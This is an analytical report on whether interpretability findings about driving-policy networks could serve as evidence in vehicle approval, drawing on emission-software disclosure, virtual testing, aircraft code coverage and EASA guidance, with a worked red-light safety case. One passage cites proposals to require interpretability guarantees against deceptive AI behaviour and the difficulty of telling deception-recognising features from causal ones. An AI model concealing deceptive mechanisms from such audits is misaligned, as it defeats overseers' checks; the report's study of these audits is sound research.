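Developers retrain driving policies frequently. Tesla moved its supervised driving software from version 12 to version 14 between early 2024 and October 2025, with many smaller releases in between. For internal evidence, the number of releases matters less than how much of the network the developer retrained, which a version number does not show.

### Do findings survive retraining?

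The best evidence comes from fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further on new examples. *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs trained on language models to versions of those models fine-tuned for conversation. The SAEs still reproduced the activations well in Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but failed in Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

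Whole circuits can also survive fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined how the language model Llama 7B tracks which object is in which box. The circuit found in the original model also accounted for most of the performance on this task in versions fine-tuned on instructions or arithmetic. Those versions were better at the task because the circuit had improved.

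However, a feature that survives retraining can still stop influencing what the model does. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 to stop producing toxic text. The components that promoted such text hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers could restore the toxic behaviour by making them easier to activate. Similarly, a probe might detect red lights in a retrained driving policy as well as before, even though later layers had started to ignore that information, or retraining might bypass an old fault without removing it.

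After fine-tuning, engineers could first apply the old probe to the new policy. If it still works, the policy still encodes the information in much the same way. If it fails but a newly trained probe succeeds, the policy now encodes the information differently, and any monitor that relied on the old direction needs replacing. If both fail, the policy may have lost the information, and engineers should test red lights first. In every case, they have to repeat the interventions before they can claim that the policy uses the information as it did before.

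These studies leave out the hardest case, in which a developer trains a new network from a random start or changes its architecture. There is then no reason to expect the old directions to mean anything. Someone has to retrain the SAE and name its features again. Only the written plan of the analysis can be reused, along with the labelled frames if the cameras have not changed.

### What it costs to repeat the analysis

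Repeating an intervention takes little computing. Suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 recorded approaches to red lights, each with 40 frames, and runs every frame once through the intact policy and ten times with altered features, including random ones as controls. That makes 4.4 million runs. If the car's computer processes 20 frames a second, it could finish them in about 61 hours.

Road tests are far slower. Checking a limit of one violation in 100,000 takes 300,000 approaches to red lights. At one a minute, that is 5,000 hours of driving. Ten cars that each drive eight hours a day would need about two months, so they could not repeat the test for every monthly update.

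The comparison makes internal evidence look better than it is, though, because only the drives measure a failure rate. The alternative that takes less compute than an intervention is usually to run the intact policy on the same recorded frames and count the planned stops, which needs only 400,000 of the 4.4 million runs and no SAE. A manufacturer should do this after every update anyway. Closed-loop simulation takes more compute, but it tests what the car would do next.

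Most of the cost of an internal analysis is skilled labor. Someone has to check whether the features' names still describe them accurately, investigate results that have changed, and explain those results to an authority. For narrow claims, such as the one about red lights, a manufacturer could automate the routine part and call in people only when a score falls below a preset limit.

Spot checks of the analysis would fit the audits that already exist. The EU's certificate for a safety management system lasts up to three years, and the authority may check at any time that the manufacturer still meets its conditions. The manufacturer could write the analysis into its release procedure, along with a minimum score and the tests required if an update scores below it. The authority would approve the procedure once, then pick a few updates at random and repeat the analysis itself. The authority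 would still need the exact weights of each version it picked, so the manufacturer would have to archive every network it released.

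## Cases in which regulators came to accept or demand inside evidence

Regulators have looked beyond a product's measured behaviour before. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU made carmakers describe their emission-control software. UN vehicle regulators accept some simulated tests in place of physical ones, and aviation authorities ask which parts of an aircraft's code the tests have executed. In each case assessors could check the new evidence against something independent, such as an exhaust measurement or a written requirement, but they have fewer such checks for a learned driving policy.

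### Emission software after Volkswagen

The EU's old laboratory test for exhaust emissions lasted 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and followed a strictly defined pattern. Volkswagen's software detected the test and kept nitrogen oxide emissions low while it lasted. The first warning came from behavioural evidence, when the Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal broke in 2015, several countries retested diesel cars on the road, and almost all exceeded the limits, some more than tenfold, according to the European Court of Auditors.

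Road tests could not show why a car emitted too much. Since 2007, EU law had banned defeat devices, which weaken emission control outside the test, but it allowed exceptions, for example to protect the engine. High emissions on a cold day might have come from an illegal defeat device or from permitted engine protection. To tell which, an authority needed to know what the software was designed to do. Manufacturers did not have to disclose this, and authorities did not check for defeat devices.

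The EU therefore required manufacturers to declare their emission strategies. A base strategy runs at all speeds and engine loads unless an auxiliary strategy replaces or modifies it under certain conditions, such as extreme cold. The latest version of this requirement is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), which has applied to new types of car since 29 November 2026. For each auxiliary strategy it documents, the manufacturer must explain why the strategy is technically necessary, give the exact conditions that switch it on and off, and estimate its effect on emissions and how often it will run.

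The authority may approve an auxiliary strategy only on certain grounds, such as safe operation or preventing sudden engine damage. The conditions that switch the strategy on must also follow from the technical characteristics of the emission controls, not from the limits of the official test. For example, a strategy that stops injecting a cleaning fluid could qualify if it does so at temperatures where the injection system cannot work, but not if it does so just below the lowest test temperature for no technical reason.

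Manufacturers supply two sets of documents. The formal package identifies the software versions and describes each strategy, the measurements that activate it and the resulting increase in emissions. The extended package adds a diagram of the system and evidence for each justification, in at most 100 pages plus attachments. Neither has to include source code. In a 2025 draft of the rules, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the extended package was strictly confidential and could stay with the manufacturer, while independent testers could request the formal package. *AES BES Webinar July 24* (2024), from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, lists two UN Regulations that also require manufacturers to document their strategies.

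Authorities can check these descriptions against the car's exhaust. The car must also indicate when an auxiliary strategy is running, and the authority may test this indicator. If emissions rise while the indicator is off, or while it is on outside the declared conditions, the manufacturer has not explained the rise. Authorities that check cars already on sale may vary temperature, altitude or trip length around the limits of the official test. They can also look for software that reacts to the test equipment, for example to the extra pressure that a measuring device causes at the tailpipe. The regulation leaves the list of test variations open so that manufacturers cannot predict them.

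### What disclosure achieved

Diesel cars became much cleaner, but disclosure was only one of several reforms. Cars built to the Euro 5 standard had emitted an average of about 800 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, against a limit of 180. Euro 6 cars had averaged about 450, against a limit of 80. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed a new on-road test with a limit of 168. The European Court of Auditors mainly credits better exhaust treatment, without which cars could not have passed. The new road test, which provides behavioural evidence, probably did more than the disclosed documents to bring about this improvement.

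The European Court of Auditors could not yet measure the full effect of the EU's vehicle emissions reforms after Dieselgate, because some were not yet in force. It warned in *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain, warn Auditors* (2019) that manufacturers might find ways around the new tests and that high costs might limit independent testing.

Enforcement had been the older weakness, and a duty to disclose how software works is of little use if nobody compares the disclosure with the car. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, reports that none of the authorities at the European Parliament's hearings had enforced the 2007 ban or checked cars beyond the approval test. By the time of the auditors' review, no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaching type-approval rules, whereas the United States had obtained a $2.8 billion criminal fine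 from Volkswagen.

The current rules also have gaps. Manufacturers may omit a strategy if, for example, the official tests already substantially include the conditions that activate it. The final text added to the draft another ground for approval, the physical limitations of the emission control system. This ground is broad because the manufacturer chose the system. The Commission states that approving the documents does not prove that a car is free of manipulation.

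The comparison with a driving policy fails mainly because engineers write emission strategies. They decided that the software should inject less fluid below a certain temperature, so the company can list that condition and is lying if it knowingly hides it. A driving policy might follow the car ahead through a red light without anyone having decided that it should. The manufacturer would have to discover this behavior before it could declare it, and until then could honestly sign a false declaration.

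### Simulated tests in place of physical ones

Simulation became acceptable in vehicle approval one regulation at a time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN regulators first allowed virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones for particular functions, including emergency braking in cars. In June 2025 GRVA adopted a similar provision for emergency braking in heavy vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131*. These were good places to start because the physical tests already existed, so a technical service can run the same approach to a stationary car on a track and in the simulator and compare the speeds and distances.

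That November, France proposed a general guideline on virtual tests for approval, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025). Up to 55 people attended a workshop on it on 7 May 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most of them wanted to base the guideline on the new ADS regulation, which already contains credibility requirements for simulation, rather than on the older braking rule. They also agreed that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing.

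The details are still in dispute. Participants at a later workshop discussed a proposal by the UK and the European Commission, based on Regulation No. 185, and a "multi-layer approach" from the carmakers' association OICA. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the outstanding issues include assessors' qualifications, credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. Participants suggested another workshop in January and a small working group.

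A safety margin matters most when a car only just passes. Suppose a simulated car stops 0.6 metres before a pedestrian dummy, and comparisons with track tests show that the simulator can overstate this gap by up to e metres. If the rules also require a margin of m metres, the car passes only if

0.6 − e > m

With an error of 0.4 metres and a margin of 0.1, it passes. With an error of 0.8 metres, the real car might hit the dummy, so the simulation cannot replace the track test whatever the margin. Credibility levels relate to how accurate a simulator has to be for a given use. An authority could reasonably demand less accuracy from a simulator that only helps to choose track tests than from one that replaces them.

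An analysis of a network's activations cannot be checked as directly. A tape measure can show where the car stopped, but no instrument on a track can measure whether it stopped because of the light. Assessors can only test the explanation's predictions. A manufacturer could write these down before the tests and then count how many come true. For example, it could predict that the car will stop at 200 red lights with no car ahead and will ignore the colour of nearby vehicles.

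The features in Gagvani and colleagues' planner predicted braking so poorly that a simulator with the same accuracy would not replace any track test. Other methods may predict better, and a record of accurate predictions would give authorities a reason to trust those methods in cases that are hard to test.

### Structural coverage of aircraft software

DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software that the American and European aviation authorities accept as a way to comply with their rules. Developers write requirements, derive tests from them, and then measure how much of the code the tests execute. This measurement, called structural coverage, uses the inside of the software to judge whether the tests were thorough enough.

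The measurement becomes stricter as the consequences of failure become worse. For software whose failure would be major but not disastrous, the tests must execute every statement. For the most critical software, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an aircraft may deploy its thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, only if the pilot has pulled a lever and at least one main wheel is on the ground. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

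| Lever pulled | Left wheel on ground | Right wheel on ground | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and second tests differ only in the lever, the first and third only in the left wheel, and the third and fourth only in the right wheel. The outcome changes in each pair, so each condition can change the outcome by itself.

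If the tests leave some code unexecuted, the developers have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose. Structural coverage can therefore expose a function that nobody asked for, which tests based on requirements alone could miss. An authority can check the result because it can read both the requirements and the code, and software can count the executed lines.

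The same measurement is almost worthless for a neural network, because what the network has learned is in its weights rather than its code. The program that runs a typical network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every frame, so a single picture can execute almost all of the code. Developers could instead check whether each neuron outputs zero in some tests and a positive number in others, but this would show little about how the neurons work together. A network of 300 such neurons, the size of the aircraft collision-avoidance network in the verification competition, has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of zero and positive outputs. Many of these can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

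The development process is also a problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, in which developers repeatedly adjust data and models, and DO-178C, which has them work through documented phases. It also cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and limits on the system's architecture each met only some of the certification objectives.

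### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to check the data, the training and the trained model through a process it calls "learning assurance". Its concept paper of March 2024 sets out this process for systems that assist or work with humans. The paper is guidance for future approvals, not binding law.

EASA asks developers to show that their verification covers the whole operational design domain, rather than to measure how much of the code their tests reach. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains one approach EASA suggests, in which developers divide the range of conditions into boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. An authority can then count the boxes and see which are empty. But ten conditions, such as light and visibility,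 each divided into ten intervals, produce ten billion boxes. The boxes also cover only the conditions that someone thought to include.

EASA's approach to explainability comes closer to asking for internal evidence than the vehicle rules do. EASA says developers should identify who needs explanations, including certification authorities and accident investigators, and document the methods that meet those needs. The explanations should help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and support the "absence of unintended behaviours". EASA's examples include heat maps, pictures of activations and the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network.

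EASA rightly calls these examples illustrative, since heat maps and feature names can both mislead. None of them involves changing an activation to see what it causes, which is the experiment required to support a claim about a policy's reasons. EASA also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, so a good explanation could not make up for poor evidence of performance.

EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. It will initially exclude models trained on labelled examples from the two highest levels of criticality for aircraft software, which cover failures that could kill people. A driving policy that controls a car without a driver would probably fall into one of these levels, so for now EASA would not approve such a system, even with internal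 evidence.

EASA's formal rules are still proposals. In November 2025 it published draft specifications on trustworthy AI, which also respond to the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, from the aviation trade press, reports that the specifications initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and forbid systems to keep learning in operation, and that a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation law. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. In June 2026 EASA released a further draft of its concept paper for comment, extending it to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

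ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, is also unfinished. It builds on DO-178C, and regulators will probably recognise it as a means of compliance, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found it still marked as a draft in October, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. Assessors of aircraft software can look up what coverage a test suite needs, but they have no comparable rule for an explanation of a network.

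### When regulators trusted the new evidence

Regulators asked for each kind of evidence to fill a specific gap in testing. Road tests could not distinguish emissions cheating from engine protection, physical tests were too few to cover every situation, and passing every required test could not rule out untested code in aircraft software. In each case the evidence had a definite form, so an assessor could see when something was missing. Regulators also kept using tests. Cars still need a road test when manufacturers submit emission documents, and a simulator's credibility depends on matching physical results.

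In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a similar principle for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification (a formal check of its reliability) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk.

The same distinction would suit a sparse autoencoder. It would not need qualification if it were used only to suggest tests, but it would need qualification before a manufacturer could omit tests based on its results.

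### The missing specification

A serious objection to using these precedents is that a neural network has no document stating what should be inside it. Assessors can compare the inside of aircraft software with its written requirements, and that of emission software with its declared strategies. Developers of a neural network can specify that the car must stop at red lights, but not which features the network should use or how its layers should combine them. If assessors find that a "car ahead" feature influences the traffic-light score, they have no specification against which to judge whether this is an error. EASA acknowledges that developers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into more detailed ones, as they do for conventional systems.

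The emission rules suggest a partial answer, because they do not specify all of the software either. They prohibit one kind of dependence, in which emission control changes because the car has reached the limits of an official test. A manufacturer could write similar requirements for a driving policy, for example that the colour of the car ahead must not affect whether the policy stops at a red light. Engineers could then check the requirement by editing images and, if the features are reliable enough, by changing activations. For this requirement, editing images is easier and may be all the authority needs.

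Such requirements can cover only the dependences that somebody has thought of. Structural coverage is valuable partly because it identifies every line that the tests missed, including lines whose purpose nobody remembers. A network has no equivalent list, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours and engineers cannot pick out the ones that no requirement explains. A sparse autoencoder could in principle supply a list of features to check against the requirements, but Korznikov and colleagues' experiment showed that it may miss most of the network's features. Until such lists are far more complete, an authority can check a network's internals against particular requirements but cannot use them to show that the network has learned nothing else.

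## How a claim about internals could enter an approval

A claim about a policy's internals can enter an approval most easily as a reason to run a particular test. It can also support a step in a safety case, provided the manufacturer states in advance what would refute it and the assessor can repeat the analysis. The evidence is still too weak for such a claim to replace tests or become a requirement for every car.

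### Proposals for using interpretability in safety cases

In 2020 Ward and Habli published a pattern, or reusable template, for arguing in a safety case that a machine-learning system is interpretable. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), they first ask why the project needs interpretability and then set requirements to match. This is good advice for driving, because an authority does not need a network that people can understand in general, but it may need to know whether test results carry over to untested junctions.

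Later proposals mostly concern language models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) cites Clymer and colleagues for the most ambitious, under which regulators would forbid companies to deploy an AI system without guarantees, for example from interpretability, that it does not behave deceptively. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a proposal for safety cases to use features found by sparse autoencoders. The paper considers evaluations of a model's internals "likely feasible today", but warns that researchers may struggle to tell features that merely recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it. The same problem arises with driving policies, since a feature active at red lights may have no effect on the brakes.

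*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals. For example, experts in the field of use must define the safety property, auditors must find and validate the relevant circuit, and someone must check that a correction lasts and has no side effects. Current methods fail two of the eight. They cannot find circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot translate circuits faithfully into the experts' concepts and measure how much the translation covers. The second failure matters less for red lights than for medical or legal advice, because a simulator records the true colour of the light in every frame.

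Even supporters of interpretability have doubts about it. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) describes work on models' internals as "promising, but far from perfect", and acknowledges that it is labour-intensive. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested", and would use interpretability as only one of several layers of defence. Nanda told the interviewer Wiblin in July 2025 that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins wants to rebuild safety cases for advanced AI on the methods of older safety-critical industries, such as aerospace and nuclear power.

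There is less work on driving. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that automotive researchers had not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits of explanations. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) proposes leaving the learned policy unexplained. Its safety argument would rest on a large and changing body of empirical evidence, and separate backup systems would use interpretable methods to prevent specific failures. A manufacturer that wants to explain the policy itself should therefore be able to say what the explanation adds to the test results.

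### A safety-case fragment for red lights

Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a driverless car driven by an end-to-end model. The manufacturer and all the numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

During supervised driving, the car approached 4,000 red lights and stopped at every one. By the 3/n rule used earlier for school buses, its failure rate in that mix of traffic is below about 1 in 1,300. But in 3,700 of these approaches, another car had already stopped ahead, so the car had to stop whatever colour the light was. Only the other 300 approaches tested its response to the light alone, and by the same rule they show only that its failure rate at such lights is below 1 in 100.

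The manufacturer would like credit for the other 3,700 cases. It argues that the policy detected the light in those cases too, and would have stopped even with nothing in front of it. Ward and Habli ask why a project needs interpretability, and the reason here is that ordinary driving records cannot confirm the manufacturer's claim.

| Part of the argument | Content (all figures illustrative) |
|---|---|
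| Top claim | Within its ODD, the car stops at red lights, whatever the traffic ahead does. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The car stops at red lights in ordinary traffic. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The policy plans these stops because it detects the light, and would plan them with no car ahead. |
| Sub-claim 3 | Results from ordinary traffic therefore carry over to red lights where the car is first in the queue or the car ahead drives through. |
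| Behavioural evidence | The car stopped at 4,000 of 4,000 red lights, 300 of them with an empty lane. In 1,000 scenes with an empty lane, editing the light from green to red made the policy plan a stop in 992. |
| Internal evidence | With an empty lane, removing the red-light features cancels 80 per cent of planned stops (74 to 83 per cent across five autoencoders), and removing random features cancels 2 per cent. With a stopped car ahead, removing the car-ahead features leaves 99 per cent of planned stops in place. |
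| Assumptions | The recorded scenes represent the junctions in the ODD. The policy treats edited lights like real ones. The features respond to what their names suggest. The car runs the same network that the engineers analysed. |
| Doubts that would defeat sub-claim 2 | The planned stop disappears when the car ahead is missing from the picture. Information about a moving car ahead cancels the stop. A second laboratory gets much lower figures. |
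| Doubt that would defeat the top claim | The car runs a red light in a track test. |

The top claim is about the car's behavior, because that is what the authority approves. Sub-claim 2, the mechanistic claim, only connects the tests to the untested situations. If it fails, the manufacturer still has the data from the 300 approaches with an empty lane and can collect more.

The fragment also doesn't explain why the policy still plans a fifth of the stops after the red-light features are removed. The network may hold a second copy of the information, or it may also respond to the stop line or to crossing traffic. The manufacturer should say that these stops are unexplained, because a policy that stops for crossing traffic may not stop at a red light when no traffic is crossing.

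### How the assessor would test it

The assessor first picks 500 of the 3,700 approaches with a stopped car ahead and uses software to erase that car from every frame the policy receives, leaving the red light visible. If sub-claim 2 is true, the policy should still plan to stop, though possibly further forward, at the line.

The car's motion could spoil this test. Many policies receive a record of their recent speed, so if the car is already braking, they may plan to keep braking whatever the picture shows. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier research in which a record of the car's motion was enough for a policy to do well on open-loop benchmarks. The assessor should therefore use frames from just before the braking began.

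Bad edits are another risk. Gagvani and colleagues averaged their features' responses over successful edits only, which is reasonable as long as nobody judges an edit by how the policy responded to it. Someone who has not seen the planned paths should therefore reject the bad edits. The assessor should also erase an irrelevant object, such as a parked car across the road, from the same scenes to measure how much the editing itself disturbs the policy.

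Next, the assessor tests the "car ahead" features, the kind that influenced GTRS's traffic-light score. In scenes with a red light and an empty lane, the assessor sets these features to the values they had when a car was driving through a junction and leaves the other activations unchanged. If the policy no longer plans to stop, it might follow another car through a red light. The assessor repeats the experiment with random features to check that the effect is specific to the "car ahead" features.

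Motzkus and Bernhard point out that GTRS's rule-checking heads predict the absence of a violation, so the lowest-scoring scenes are the most interesting to inspect. An assessor who looked only at the scenes in which a feature is most active could miss them.

The track tests come last. The car makes 20 runs at a red light with an empty lane, 20 behind a car that drives through the light, and 20 in whatever conditions looked risky based on the first two steps.

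### When the evidence agrees

In the first outcome, the policy still plans to stop in 498 of the 500 scenes with the car erased. Inserting a moving car's feature values cancels the stop in 5 of 500 scenes, no more than random features do. On the track, the car stops in all 60 runs. (These figures are again illustrative.)

The authority could then accept sub-claim 2 for the kinds of scene tested and give the 3,700 approaches some weight. Counting each as a tenth of an approach with an empty lane would give the manufacturer the equivalent of 670 such approaches instead of 300, and would lower the highest plausible failure rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 220. The tenth is a judgement, but the authority can state it openly and other authorities can dispute it.

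With this modest credit, the manufacturer may avoid a restriction on where the car can drive while collecting more data, but the car must still undergo every test the rules require. If the acceptance criterion is one violation in 100,000 red lights, for example, the manufacturer must still simulate a very large number of approaches.

### When the evidence conflicts

In the second outcome, the car again stops in all 60 track runs, but inserting a moving car's feature values cancels the planned stop in 90 of the 500 scenes, compared with 5 for random features. The analysis suggests that the policy might follow another car through a red light.

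Several explanations are possible. The intervention may have produced activations that no real scene would cause. The policy may plan badly in one frame and correct itself in the next, and a test on single frames would miss the correction. Or the fault may be real, and the track runs may have lacked the conditions that trigger it. Even if the conditions were right, 60 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

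The assessor should look at what the 90 scenes have in common. Suppose 70 of them were recorded at dusk, while all the track runs were in daylight. The assessor should then repeat the track runs at dusk. If the car follows another vehicle through the traffic light, the authority can refuse approval because of what the car did, and can defend that decision without a theory about features.

If the car also stops in every run at dusk, the authority has no good reason to refuse approval over the feature alone. But sub-claim 2 no longer has enough support, so the 3,700 approaches no longer get extra weight. The manufacturer has to supply more approaches in which the light is the only reason to stop, or accept a daylight-only ODD until it has them.

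The opposite conflict is easier to settle. If the car runs a red light on the track, the top claim is false, even if the analysis of the network looks excellent.

### How far a finding should move an assessor

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a finding deserves. It requires an initial probability that the claim is true, and the probability of the finding both if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose an assessor starts out 60 per cent confident in sub-claim 2. The analysis would support the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true, and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. An authority could estimate the last two figures from trials with planted faults, but here they are illustrative. After a favourable analysis, the probability that the claim is true is

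(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.82

The same rule gives the other rows of this table. The track-test rows assume that the car always stops if the claim is true.

| Result (illustrative) | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Confidence after starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable analysis | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| Unfavourable analysis | 10% | 70% | 18% |
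| Favourable analysis by a method that is right 61% of the time | 61% | 39% | 70% |
| 60 track stops, if a false claim means failing at 1 light in 10 | 100% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 60 track stops, if a false claim means failing at 1 light in 100 | 100% | 55% | 73% |

An unfavourable analysis changes the assessor's judgement nearly twice as much as a favourable one, because this method gives a favourable result to almost a third of the policies that should fail. Authorities should therefore give unfavourable results more weight than favourable ones.

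In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, features' responses to edited images matched the direction of their effect on braking 61 per cent of the time. That is a narrower measure than whether a safety claim is true, but the third row uses it to show how little a method of that quality would add.

The last two rows show when internal evidence is worth having. If a policy that ignores the light fails at one light in ten, 60 track runs will almost certainly expose the fault, and the analysis adds little. If it fails at one in 100, passing the same runs is weaker evidence than a favourable analysis. The analysis loses this advantage if it also tends to miss rare faults. If 60 per cent of policies with such a fault received a favourable result, that result would raise the assessor's confidence only to 69 per cent, less than the track runs do.

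An assessor should not apply the rule separately to the edited images and the intervention as if they were independent evidence. Both start from the same recorded scenes, so an unrepresentative set of scenes could make both results misleading.

### Choosing tests and explaining incidents

The red-light example uses internal evidence to choose tests and to support a claim. Such evidence could also be used in other ways. The more an authority relies on an internal finding without a test to confirm it, the more the rules would have to specify.

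Helping to choose tests is the least demanding role for evidence about internals, because a wrong lead wastes only the time spent testing it. Regulation No. 185 needs no amendment. The UN guidance gives examples alongside the regulatory text, so its entry on selecting scenarios could mention analysis of the network as a source of candidate scenarios. If the first edition omits this, a later one could add it, since the UN working group on automated driving will maintain the guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Among ISO standards, the natural place is an annex of ISO 21448 on "Implications for Machine Learning", which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists in an overview of the field. US rules need no change, though NHTSA could recommend the practice in its planned guidance on validation.

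Explaining an incident or proving a fix is harder, because a plausible but wrong explanation could lead engineers to correct the wrong thing. The UN rules already call for manufacturers to provide root causes. They would also have to require manufacturers to keep the camera frames and the exact version of the network so that others could repeat the analysis. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed amendments on safety management and in-service reporting in October 2026. This requirement would fit among them.

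A requirement specific to end-to-end models will take longer. Under Japan's proposal, regulators would first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

ISO could publish a worked example of an analysis done before and after a fix. Work on a suitable technical report began on 2 June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards body. In the United States, NHTSA can already request an analysis during an investigation. An ordinary record-keeping regulation could require companies to archive every network they release.

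### Monitoring in service and supporting a claim

A monitor that reads activations has to work in every frame with no engineer present, so it needs better evidence than is needed for an explanation that people can check at leisure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that developers can add monitoring without abandoning end-to-end learning. The UN guidance would have to require manufacturers to report the failures a monitor misses, its false alarms, and how it compares with a monitor that uses only the car's motion and planned path. Manufacturers would have to repeat these measurements after each update.

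Regulators already have a category that the alarms might fit. The European Commission's October paper on safety indicators distinguishes outcomes, such as crashes, from "leading indicators", such as near misses. ISO could define the measurements in a technical report, listed in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, that it began on the same day as the one on use cases. NHTSA's possible guidance chapters include one on data monitoring and reporting.

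When a finding supports a claim in a safety case, as in the red-light example, the authority relies partly on the analysis. The UN guidance should then recommend the same controls as in the example, a plan filed in advance, and a list of results that would defeat the claim. But guidance cannot create new duties, so making these binding needs an amendment to Regulation No. 185, as does a rule that assessors must understand machine learning. There is an opening for both changes, because the European Commission's October overview of testing lists the suitability of the safety case and the generation of evidence among the subjects that need more work.

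The UN's AI group could help with the principle. Its drafting agenda for the risk management chapter includes "confidence through multiple sources of evidence" and "assurance arguments", and the group will discuss the chapter's open issues on 14 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The chapter probably won't specify how good an analysis must be.

ISO is better placed to do that because it counts the trained model among the "AI elements" that ISO/PAS 8800 covers, so a claim about the model is within the standard's scope. The technical report on metrics could specify how to calculate a necessity score and how many autoencoders to train. In the United States, NHTSA's chapter on safety cases could recommend the same method, but requiring it would take a regulation or a condition attached to an individual exemption.

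### Replacing tests and setting a pass mark

If a finding about a policy's internals replaces a test, a mistake in the analysis may stay hidden because nobody runs the test that would have exposed it. The UN rules require simulation, track tests and road tests, so regulators would have to amend the rules to say which tests a manufacturer may leave out and on what evidence. As with virtual testing, regulators could first require a long record of predictions that physical tests confirmed. ISO would need to specify how to validate the analysis software and estimate its errors.

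A formal proof is a better candidate for this role than a sparse autoencoder. Ghalan and colleagues' method covers every level of blended fog between two pictures, so a regulator might let it replace some of the simulated runs at those levels, once someone has shown that blended fog resembles real fog. A proof would have less to replace under US law, because manufacturers choose their own tests before they certify a car, and NHTSA would still run its own under the planned competence standard.

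A pass/fail requirement is the most demanding role a claim about internals could have, and no existing method is close to supporting one. The proposal to bar AI systems without guarantees from interpretability would depend on such a requirement. Regulation No. 185 would need a threshold, and ISO would need a full standard with a test method that gives the same result in every laboratory and for every kind of network. NHTSA would have to show that the measure is objective and concerns the vehicle's performance.

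A pass mark would also give developers a reason to train their policies to show a clear red-light feature, which would make the feature less reliable as evidence of how the car decides to stop.
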